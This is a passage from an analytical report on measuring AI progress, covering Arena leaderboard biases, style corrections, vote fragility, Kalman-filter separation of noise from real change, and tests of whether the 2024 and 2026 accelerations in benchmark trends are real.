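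The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their main text. These figures can't both be right, because testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain. Even a 50-point gain would require a spread of 27 points between the variants' scores, far more than random error produces after thousands of votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation combines luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to find the best model. They estimate the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above.

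The operators are probably right that luck alone adds little to a model's score once it has thousands of votes, but their reply is less convincing on incentives. The programmer Simon Willison objected that letting companies test dozens of models and hide the losing scores encourages them to game the leaderboard. The variant that wins on Arena may also be the one that best suits its voters rather than the most capable.

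Access to data could matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google models each received about a fifth of all the site's data. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. More contests make a rating more precise and also give the developer more examples of what visitors ask. About 7% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

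To test how useful Arena data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with a language model as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against Llama 3.1 8B, while the version with Arena data as 70% of its training examples won 49.9%, a difference equivalent to about 200 rating points. The MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. It does show that a model can improve greatly on this kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

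Arena also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed. It promised clearer rules, and in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until the models had received enough votes after release. Readers can tell from the label that a score may partly reflect luck, but not how many variants the developer tried.

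### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with headings and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction that adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ (gamma) is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z starts as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

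Dividing by the two answers' combined length makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 500 and 520. LMSYS then standardised the values to make the effects of different features comparable.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, a length advantage of one standard deviation therefore raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

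*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French arena, explains that giving every model its own rating accounts for stable differences between models. The style effects therefore come largely from contests in which a model writes more or less than usual. But a model's longer answers may also contain more useful information. LMSYS warned about this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. In such cases, the correction removes some of the effect of real quality along with that of style.

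Whether style distorts a rating depends on what the rating is for. Users want clear headings and full explanations from an assistant, so someone choosing a product has good reason to use the unadjusted rating. A forecaster tracking latent capability should prefer the adjusted one, because a developer can often make a model's answers longer without making it more capable. It is safest to report both, since a jump that appears only in the unadjusted series is probably due to a change in style. A developer could test this by telling the old model to write at the new model's usual length and having users vote between the two models' answers.

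The size of the style correction also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style because style affected search votes differently.

### A few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

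Removing an upset loss by a model that had a 90% chance of winning changes the fit almost twice as much as removing a loss in an even contest. Even so, removing one such loss changes the rating of a model with 5,000 votes by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Two votes can reverse a ranking only when the models are almost tied, so the result shows that first place can be fragile without showing that ratings are wildly inaccurate.

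In the same check on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also had only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. Professional basketball rankings were about as fragile as some of the AI leaderboards, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

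Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes changed the leader. On average, it took about 13 times as many changes to make one model overtake another with no overlap in their confidence intervals as it took to swap their ranks. Random changes barely affected the order, and even after 30 carefully chosen reversals, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.985 with the original. These worst cases matter if someone is trying to manipulate the leaderboard, but the confidence intervals are a better guide to ordinary random error.

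### Contests between similar models

A progress series often compares a model with its predecessor from the same company, and the Bradley-Terry model is least accurate for such pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (θ_A − θ_B)

The estimates of k, which was set at 1 for unrelated models, were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied only 60.3%. Those rates correspond to rating leads of 105 and 73 points.

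A likely reason is that similar models share most of their quirks, so voters compare the few details that differ, and the better model wins more consistently. The multiplier for versions falls to about 1.2 when ties are counted, because similar models also tie more often. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave estimates in the same direction, but with wide intervals.

The overall ranking hardly changes after the correction, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The average model moves by 2.2 points and none by more than 8. Someone who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one should therefore have users compare the two directly. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 such votes give the win rate to within 3 percentage points. But a forecaster shouldn't add these results to a series that also compares different companies' models, because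 steps within a company would then look larger than equal steps between companies.

Bakshi and colleagues also found that the variance of the 2024 votes was 1.7 times what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for independent votes, which would make standard errors about 30% larger. One possible reason is that the same person can vote many times, though the public data doesn't identify voters.

### Building a progress series from ratings

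The forecaster first needs a fixed set of opponents, ideally from several companies and with a wide range of ratings. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, compares every new model with the same 20 opponents on 70 prompts, or 1,400 comparisons per model. It uses a language model as the judge, so the judge and its prompt must stay the same too. The tester should add stronger opponents before new models win nearly every comparison, and keep the old ones to link new ratings to earlier ones.

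The best option is to collect new votes on old models, using current prompts. If those models are no longer available, the next best option is to refit all the ratings from one set of votes, keeping the weight of each language and prompt type constant across periods. The forecaster should take every rating in the series from that fit, with the style adjustment switched on.

For models that developers tested privately, the fit should include only votes cast after release. If the published rating doesn't separate earlier votes from later ones, the forecaster can subtract the expected gain from luck, which is at most 1.54s for ten variants. When the number of variants, N, is unknown, it is better to show the result for several values of N or leave the model out.

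Suppose a new model makes its debut 70 points above the rating its predecessor received a year earlier. The corrections might work out like this:

| Correction | Remaining gain |
|---|---|
| None | 70 points |
| Rate both models against the same opponents on current prompts | 60 points |
| Adjust for length and formatting | 35 points |
| Use only votes from after the release | 25 points |

The expected win rate against the predecessor falls from 60% to 54%. If each model has 3,000 votes and the errors are independent, the rating gain of about 25 points has a standard error of 9 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 43 points.

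## Separating noise from true change over time

Once the scores are on a common scale and each has a standard error, the forecaster can ask how much of the change between releases is real. The answer depends partly on which releases the series includes.

A frontier series is biased towards lucky scores, as is a preference leaderboard when developers publish only the best of several variants. If five equally good models are tested and their errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 1.16 standard errors above their true level, or 3.5 points if the standard error is 3 points. A constant bias would not affect the measured change between records, but the bias grows with the number of contenders. If the record is the highest score among two equally good models one year and ten the next, the expected bias rises from 0.56 to 1.54 standard errors, which adds about 3 points of false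 progress at the same standard error.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, calculated how large this bias can get in machine-learning contests. If 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 90% and take a test with 3,000 questions, the best score will average 91.7%. A newcomer with a true accuracy of 91.1% would be better than all of them but have only a 10% chance of matching that score. The bias shrinks when the models differ in quality or tend to miss the same questions. When both conditions held, the winning score averaged 91.0%, still a percentage point above the best model's expected accuracy. Far fewer models compete at the AI frontier, so the bias there is probably smaller.

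A frontier series also never falls, because it includes only record scores. When a later model scores below a lucky record, the series leaves it out, even though such reversals are the best evidence of noise.

Counting only records that beat the last one by a clear margin removes some false records, but also some real ones. *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (Edery, Kostinski and colleagues, 2013) studied random walks with no trend and found that noise increased the number of apparent records. In one noise-free case, requiring a margin as large as the average step removed 63% of the records, all of them real. The loss would be smaller in a series with a strong upward trend.

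### Four versions of the same history

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers prepared each series in four ways to see whether the choice affected their conclusions:

| Version | What it contains | Drawback for measuring volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Models that beat every earlier release | Favours lucky scores and never falls |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Mixes companies whose models differ in level |
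| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated every day until a new record | Depends on how often companies release models |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next | Fills the gaps with values nobody measured |

More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster. Suppose the best capability inside AI companies rises by 15 points a year. If they release a new model every six months, the daily maximum is three months out of date on average, and switching to monthly releases reduces that lag to half a month. The series therefore gains an extra two and a half months of progress, about 3 points, during the switch. Interpolation avoids most of this effect, but it turns a handful of releases into 365 values a year, and treating those as separate observations would make any estimate look far too precise.

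Other researchers use similar rules. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits growth curves to the highest score so far. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people from how well AI models do on them, keeps the best model in each two-month window. The windows are evenly spaced, but picking the best model in each still favours models whose scores were raised by luck.

To measure volatility, it is better to choose releases by a rule that ignores their scores, as the named-release version does. The forecaster should then follow one company's main models at a time or estimate a separate level for each company. Otherwise, a strong model from one company followed by a weaker one from another looks like noise.

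### A model with two kinds of change

The local-level model with drift separates lasting changes from temporary errors:

y(t) = θ(t) + e(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + μ + u(t)

Here y(t) is the measured score of release t, θ(t) is its latent capability in the units of the index, and μ is the average gain per release. The measurement error, e(t), has variance s² and does not carry over to later releases. The shock, u(t), is the amount by which the true change differs from μ, and it does carry over. Its variance is q, so the true volatility is √q.

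This is one of the simplest state-space models, which separate an unobserved, changing quantity from noisy readings of it. If s is zero, the model becomes the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. If q is zero, it becomes a straight line with independent errors. Ecologists face the same choice when they count animals. Humbert, Mills and colleagues point out in *A better way to estimate population trends* that ordinary regression ignores real fluctuations in a population, while a common alternative ignores errors in the counts.

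Subtracting one score from the next gives the observed change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + u(t) + e(t) − e(t−1)

The shock and the two errors are independent, so their variances add:

variance of observed changes = q + 2s²

The next observed change is μ + u(t+1) + e(t+1) − e(t). The error e(t) appears in both changes with opposite signs, which gives them a covariance of −s². A lucky score makes one gain too large and the next too small by the same amount. Changes further apart have no error in common, so their covariance is zero. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between neighbouring changes:

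correlation = −s² / (q + 2s²)

The correlation is −0.5 if all the variation around the trend is noise and zero if none of it is. Koopman (2016) derives the same results in *Local Level Model* for a series without drift, and drift doesn't affect the variance or covariance.

### A worked example

Suppose the changes in an index with no upper limit have a variance of 25, so the apparent volatility is 5 points. The standard error of each score, estimated from repeated tests and the number of questions, is 3 points. Noise contributes 2 × 3² = 18 to the variance, or 72% of it, which leaves q = 25 − 18 = 7 as the variance of the true changes. The true volatility is √7, or about 2.6 points, and the correlation between neighbouring changes should be −9/25, or −0.36.

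The correction has a large effect on long forecasts. If all the variation were real, the change in capability over ten releases would have a standard deviation of 5 × √10, or about 16 points. With q at 7, the standard deviation is about 8 points. It is smaller because only true shocks accumulate over the ten releases, while measurement error affects just the first and last scores.

The result is sensitive to s, as the table shows for a fixed observed variance of 25. The last column gives the share of a surprise that is treated as real under the method described below.

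| Standard error (s) | Share of variance from noise | q | True volatility | Share of a surprise counted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 32% | 17 | 4.1 points | 84% |
| 2.5 points | 50% | 12.5 | 3.5 points | 73% |
| 3.0 points | 72% | 7 | 2.6 points | 57% |
| 3.5 points | 98% | 0.5 | 0.7 points | 18% |

If 2s² is larger than the observed variance, the formula gives a negative q, which is impossible. Either the standard error is too high, successive scores share part of their error, or the observed variance is low by chance.

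### What the filter does with a surprising score

The Kalman filter estimates the latent capability after each new release. It starts with a prediction, the last estimate plus the trend, and then moves part of the way towards the new score:

new estimate = prediction + k × (score − prediction)

The gain, k, is the share of the surprise that the filter counts as a real change. It depends on the variance of the prediction's error, p:

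k = p / (p + s²)

After the update, the estimate's error variance is ks². The next prediction is less certain because another shock will occur, with p = ks² + q. In the worked example, the gain is 0.64 at the second release and 0.59 at the third, and soon settles at about 0.57.

Suppose the filter's estimate for the last model is 148 and the trend is 2 points per release, so the prediction for the new model is 150. The new model scores 160, which is 10 points above the prediction. The filter raises its estimate by 5.7 points, from 150 to 155.7, because the other 4.3 points are probably luck. The new estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3 for the score alone, because it also uses earlier releases. After adjusting for the trend, the newest score has a weight of 57%, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 10%.

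A related method, smoothing, also uses later scores to revise earlier estimates. It gives the best estimate of past capability, but the smoothed line understates volatility because it averages away some real shocks along with the noise. In this example, changes along the line would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, although the true volatility is 2.6. The forecaster should take volatility from the fitted value of q, not from the smoothed line.

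### Temporary errors and lasting shifts

An unusually high score can come from a temporary error or a lasting shift in capability. The table shows each score's distance from the old trend, and both cases begin 10 points above it.

| Release | Score after a temporary error | Filter's estimate | Score after a lasting shift | Filter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 10 | 8.2 |
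| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 9.7 |

The first score is the same in both cases. The next release gives some evidence, but real scores won't follow either pattern exactly. Observed changes here have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the 10-point difference between the two cases at release 2 is only about two standard deviations. Retesting the first model, preferably on new questions, gives evidence sooner because its capability is fixed.

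A change of slope produces a third pattern. If the trend doubles from 2 to 4 points per release but the filter is still set to 2, scores will eventually exceed its predictions by about 3.5 points on average. A single surprise has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the forecaster needs a run of them to notice the change. Koopman also describes a version of the model in which the slope can change over time, but that version has another variance to estimate.

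The ordinary filter assumes that errors and shocks are normally distributed, so it counts the same share of every surprise as real, however large. A grading bug that added 40 points to a score would raise the estimate by 23. A forecaster can allow for rare, large errors by giving e(t) a distribution with heavier tails, which reduces the effect of extreme scores. Giving u(t) heavier tails instead lets the estimate follow a sudden jump quickly. When extreme scores are rare, the data provide little evidence for choosing between these options, so knowledge of how the test might fail matters more.

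### Uneven gaps and uneven errors

Companies don't release models at regular intervals. If shocks accumulate steadily over time, the forecaster can measure μ and q per month and multiply both by the number of months between releases, d:

variance of observed change = qd + s₁² + s₂²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. They don't grow with the gap, so noise matters most when releases are close together. Suppose the q of 7 in the worked example applies to a three-month gap:

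| Gap between releases | Variance from true shocks | Variance from noise | Share from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.3 | 18 | 89% |
| 3 months | 7 | 18 | 72% |
| 12 months | 28 | 18 | 39% |

When releases are more frequent, noise therefore makes up a larger share of each change. The forecaster can roughly check the model by plotting the variance of changes against the length of the gap. If the model is right, the points should follow a straight line that starts at 2s² and rises by q a month. If each training run instead brings its own shock regardless of how long it takes, the variance will depend on the number of releases.

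Standard errors of capability estimates also differ between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a median standard error of 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth, because developers and leaderboards run the best models on more benchmarks. The expectation had been that the strongest models would have the least precise estimates, because many tests are saturated. The median standard error also roughly halved over time, from 0.197 among 2024 releases to 0.097 among 2026 releases.

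A fall like that in measurement error can make progress look steadier. If the true volatility stays at 0.10 and the errors are independent, the apparent volatility falls from 0.30 with the 2024 errors to 0.17 with the 2026 errors. The Kalman filter can correct for this by using each score's standard error. In the worked example, the gain would be 0.84 for a score with a standard error of 1.5 points and 0.25 for one with a standard error of 6 points. By contrast, Epoch AI fits its trend curves by unweighted least squares, which gives precise and imprecise scores the same weight.

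### Errors that several releases have in common

The model assumes a new, independent error at each release, but successive models often answer the same questions, so part of their error cancels in the observed changes. If half of the error variance in the worked example is common to every release, the noise variance in each change falls from 18 to 9, q rises from 7 to 16, and the true volatility is 4 points instead of 2.6. Therefore, s should include only the part of the error that varies independently from release to release.

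A lasting change of setup has the opposite effect. If new agent software adds 8 points to every later score, nothing reverses the gain, so the model counts it as a real shock. One such step among 25 changes adds about 2.5 to the observed variance, which is more than a third of the true q in the worked example. The forecaster can add a term for the new setup to the first equation:

y(t) = θ(t) + δD(t) + e(t)

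D(t) is 0 under the old setup and 1 under the new one, and δ is the effect of the switch. Estimating δ, like the bridging correction, requires scores for several models under both setups. A rescaled index can create the same kind of false step. Because an existing composite index changes scale whenever its benchmarks are revised, Zhang and colleagues instead estimated their own capability scale from individual benchmark scores.

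### How little 25 changes can show

Many AI benchmark series have only 20 to 30 usable releases. That is often enough to estimate the trend, because measurement error matters little over a long period. In the worked example, the average gain over 25 changes has a standard error of about 0.6 points per release, almost all of which comes from true shocks.

The volatility is much harder to estimate. With 25 changes, the correlation between neighbouring changes has a standard error of about 0.16, so a true correlation of −0.36 could easily be estimated as −0.05 or −0.6. If the observed variance is 25, a correlation of −0.05 implies a q of 22.5 and almost no noise, while any correlation below −0.5 implies that no real shocks occurred. Fitting the whole model at once uses the data more efficiently. By the usual large-sample approximation, the standard error of q is then about 4.8 if the forecaster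 also has to estimate s, and about 4.1 if s is known. Even when s is known, the 95% interval for a q of 7 runs from zero to about 15, so the true volatility could be anywhere from zero to 3.9 points.

Knowing s also helps prevent a worse failure, in which the fit attributes nearly all the variation to one source. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated series of 100 observations and tried to recover the true values. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the recovered values was at least 50% larger with estimated parameters than with the correct ones. When they fixed the measurement error at its true size, the share fell to 5.0%. Most of the failures occurred when measurement error was larger than the real changes, as it is in the worked example.

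Their main simulations used a quantity that tends to return to its average, which is harder to separate from noise than a random walk. They found fewer problems with the local-level model, but still some. They first noticed these problems in a study of 15 polar bears, where the estimated measurement error in the sea-ice data was close to zero for three bears, even though all 15 used overlapping areas of the same ice. A forecaster should be equally suspicious if the estimated measurement error is zero for one benchmark and large for a similar one.

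Real progress may also have momentum, which can hide the reversals that noise causes. Farmer and Lafond found that they could not reliably estimate the correlation between neighbouring changes from a single cost series, which often had only 15 or 20 points. They therefore assumed that the correlation was the same for every technology and estimated it in two ways. The results imply a correlation of about +0.24 or +0.45, whereas measurement noise creates a negative one. Part of the positive correlation may come from the data, because many of the costs were yearly averages, and averaging a random walk creates a positive correlation even when its steps are independent.

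Measurement error makes consecutive score changes negatively correlated, but momentum in AI progress would make them positively correlated, and the two effects could cancel. A noisy series could then show zero correlation and appear to have no noise. A forecaster who knows the standard error, s, from repeated tests can detect this. If s is 3 points, independent errors should produce a covariance of −9 between consecutive changes. If the observed covariance is zero, either the true changes have a positive covariance of about 9 or the errors are not independent. Averaging or interpolating scores before fitting the model can cause the same problem, which is a reason to avoid both.

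Published state-space models of AI benchmark series are hard to find. Researchers more often work in two steps. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimated each model's capability, then extended a trend line through the record-setting models to predict a gain of 1.65 units over three years. This is reasonable for projecting an average pace, but it doesn't separate true volatility from error in the capability estimates.

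With so few releases, repeated tests of the same models may be the most useful extra data. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite earlier work on animal counts which found that several counts per survey can be more useful than a longer series. The forecaster can also fit several benchmark series together and assume that they share the same ratio of q to s², as long as the result doesn't depend on any single series. Reporting q for a range of plausible standard errors is safest, because lowering s from 3 points to 2.5 nearly doubles q.

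## Testing whether an apparent acceleration is real

A series can have moderate volatility and still change pace. The best-studied example comes from 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration came from the models and how much from the tests.

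### How a breakpoint test works

A breakpoint test looks for a date on which the trend changed. A common version fits two straight lines that meet at date T:

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before T and b + c after it, so the acceleration ratio is (b + c)/b. The test tries many dates for T and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared errors.

Ho and colleagues ran such a test on their frontier series. It put the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count only ratios of at least 2 as accelerations, so this increase fell just short. A threshold of 2 detects doublings poorly, because noise will push the measured ratio below 2 for about half of all real doublings.

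The test was also run on simulated histories in which the true rate of progress was known. With a typical amount of noise, it detected a real doubling of that rate within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the typical level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

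When the simulated histories contained no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the history. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, a positive result raises that chance only to 40% at the average false-positive rate, or to 64% at the lowest, even if the test detects every real acceleration. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that need more investigation.

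One source of false alarms is a run of positive lasting shocks, which looks just like a steeper trend. The worked example in the previous section had a trend of 2 points per release, a shock variance (q) of 7 and a standard error (s) of 3 points. With these values and no acceleration, the average gain in the second half of 24 changes has a 15% chance of being at least double that in the first. If q is 1, the chance is 4%. Trying many break dates raises both figures.

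The ratio also depends on where the earlier period starts. This table uses the record scores in Epoch AI's published data, with a line drawn between the first and last model of each period. The earlier period ends with GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), and the later one ends with Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

| First model in the earlier period | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 7.8 points a year | 16.6 points a year | 2.1 |
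| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 points a year | 16.6 points a year | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 points a year | 16.6 points a year | 12 |

A fitted line is less sensitive than this because it uses all the records, but it still relies on a few imprecise early scores. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, while Gemini 3 Pro's interval is narrower, from 151.5 to 158.4.

### Eight curves on four measures

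In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested which of eight curves best predicted later scores. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of each series, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics questions. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on these three. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate.

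The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. But the series included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected.

This method is less likely than a breakpoint test to mistake chance for acceleration, because a bend caused by luck should not improve later predictions. However, it cannot distinguish a real acceleration from a lasting change in the tests. If new benchmarks made progress look faster in 2024 and testers kept using them, the steeper line would predict later scores well even if the models had improved at their old pace.

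### How new tests could bend the trend

Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's fit, the average discrimination of benchmarks released in 2024 or later is about 1.5 times that of older ones. Without the penalty on extreme values, it is about twice as high.

If the fit underestimates the discrimination of the new tests, it overestimates the capability gains behind their fast-rising scores. Suppose the new tests really have twice the discrimination of the old ones, but the penalty reduces the fitted ratio to 1.5. Steady progress would then seem to speed up by a factor of about 2/1.5, or 1.33. This rough figure is too small to account for a ratio of 1.95 by itself.

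A change in what the tests measure could add to the apparent acceleration. Suppose models steadily gain 3 units a year in reasoning and 1 unit a year in everything else. An index with a 20% weight on reasoning rises by 1.4 units a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 60%, the index rises by 2.2 units a year, so progress appears to speed up by a factor of 1.57.

METR's suite may have a similar problem. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are short, single software actions from one collection, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another. The best models' total score began to rise faster at about 25%, just as they moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Longer tasks usually require several correct steps in a row, which makes the chance of success rise more steeply with capability, but METR's curve uses one slope for both collections. The time horizon and the ECI could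 therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because they have the same flaw.

The flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is less likely to have caused the bend. Their ability estimates account for the flat range and still match METR's published horizons almost exactly, so the bend also appears on their scale.

### Evidence that the models changed

Around this time, developers began to train models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and to let them reason at length before answering. These methods work best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, where Epoch AI found the acceleration.

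The estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but that release could still explain the acceleration. A test that requires its two lines to meet can't represent a jump, so it places the break earlier than the jump. Suppose the ECI was rising by 6 points a year, gained 3.3 points at once in September and then rose by 14 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier line in April.

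Differences between companies also suggest that the models' progress really accelerated. In a November 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025. If sharper tests were the whole explanation, both companies' trends should have changed at the same time. A shift towards reasoning tests could still have favoured OpenAI, which released reasoning models first, but only because its models had really improved at reasoning.

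The faster pace has also lasted. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for models released after 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days. That is 1.65 times as fast as the earlier pace of one doubling about every seven months, or 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast across the interval. A lucky run of releases therefore probably doesn't explain the acceleration, though a lasting change in the tests would produce the same pattern.

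The evidence favours a real acceleration in mathematics and programming, probably smaller than the near-doubling in the ECI. The evidence for an acceleration in AI capability in general is much weaker, because most of the measures cover only work that a program can check.

### Using the same questions before and after

The most direct test would be to run models released from 2022 to 2026 on one unchanged set of questions. The questions would need a wide range of difficulty, so that the oldest models score above chance and the newest still make mistakes. The tester would plot the log-odds of success on each group of similar questions against release date. Because the questions stay the same, their difficulty and discrimination can't cause a bend in the plotted trend.

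| Result on the unchanged questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most kinds of question speed up in 2024 | General progress became faster |
| Only mathematics, coding and reasoning questions speed up | Progress became faster in those areas |
| No group speeds up, but the combined index does | The mix of tests changed |
| Only one company's models speed up | That company changed its methods |

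Epoch AI's mathematics index comes closest to this among the three measures that accelerated, because it uses results on individual questions. But only one of the tests it combines, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024. Older models can also be hard to run once developers withdraw them. New models may have seen old questions in training, which would create a false acceleration.

### One model, two ratios

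Anthropic faced the same problem with much less data when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 using the AECI, its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores link it to the public index, so the two scales are not directly comparable.

Anthropic split its series at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The system card for Mythos Preview gave these results:

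| Model at the break | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later period. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so an error of 1 point in Mythos Preview's score changes the later slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. Starting from Opus 4.5 more than doubles the period and adds another model, so the same error changes the slope much less.

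Neither ratio distinguishes a one-off jump from a change of slope. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend through Opus 4.6, equivalent to about five months of progress. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 1 point above that trend, within the usual error. That result fits a one-off jump at Mythos Preview. It did not lower the ratio, because Anthropic fitted its slopes only to record-setting models and Opus 4.7 had not set a record.

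### METR's review of Anthropic's index

By autumn there were more models to test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wider than the interval, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the statistical error within the main method.

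The unreleased models helped distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change of slope afterwards. Results for the newer unreleased models kept rising faster than the old trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A forecast for the next few years should use a figure like 1.63, because a one-off jump does not repeat.

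Adding unreleased models only to the later period can also distort the ratio, because companies finish models before they release them. At 29 points a year, a two-month lead adds about 5 points. The comparison therefore requires internal models in the earlier period too, or at least the dates on which Anthropic finished its released ones.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two possible reasons: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A third possibility is that part of the 1.9 reflects Anthropic catching up. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when OpenAI had already sped up and Anthropic had not. If Anthropic's models determined the industry's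 pace after that, the two estimates are consistent provided the industry's earlier pace was 1.36 times Anthropic's.

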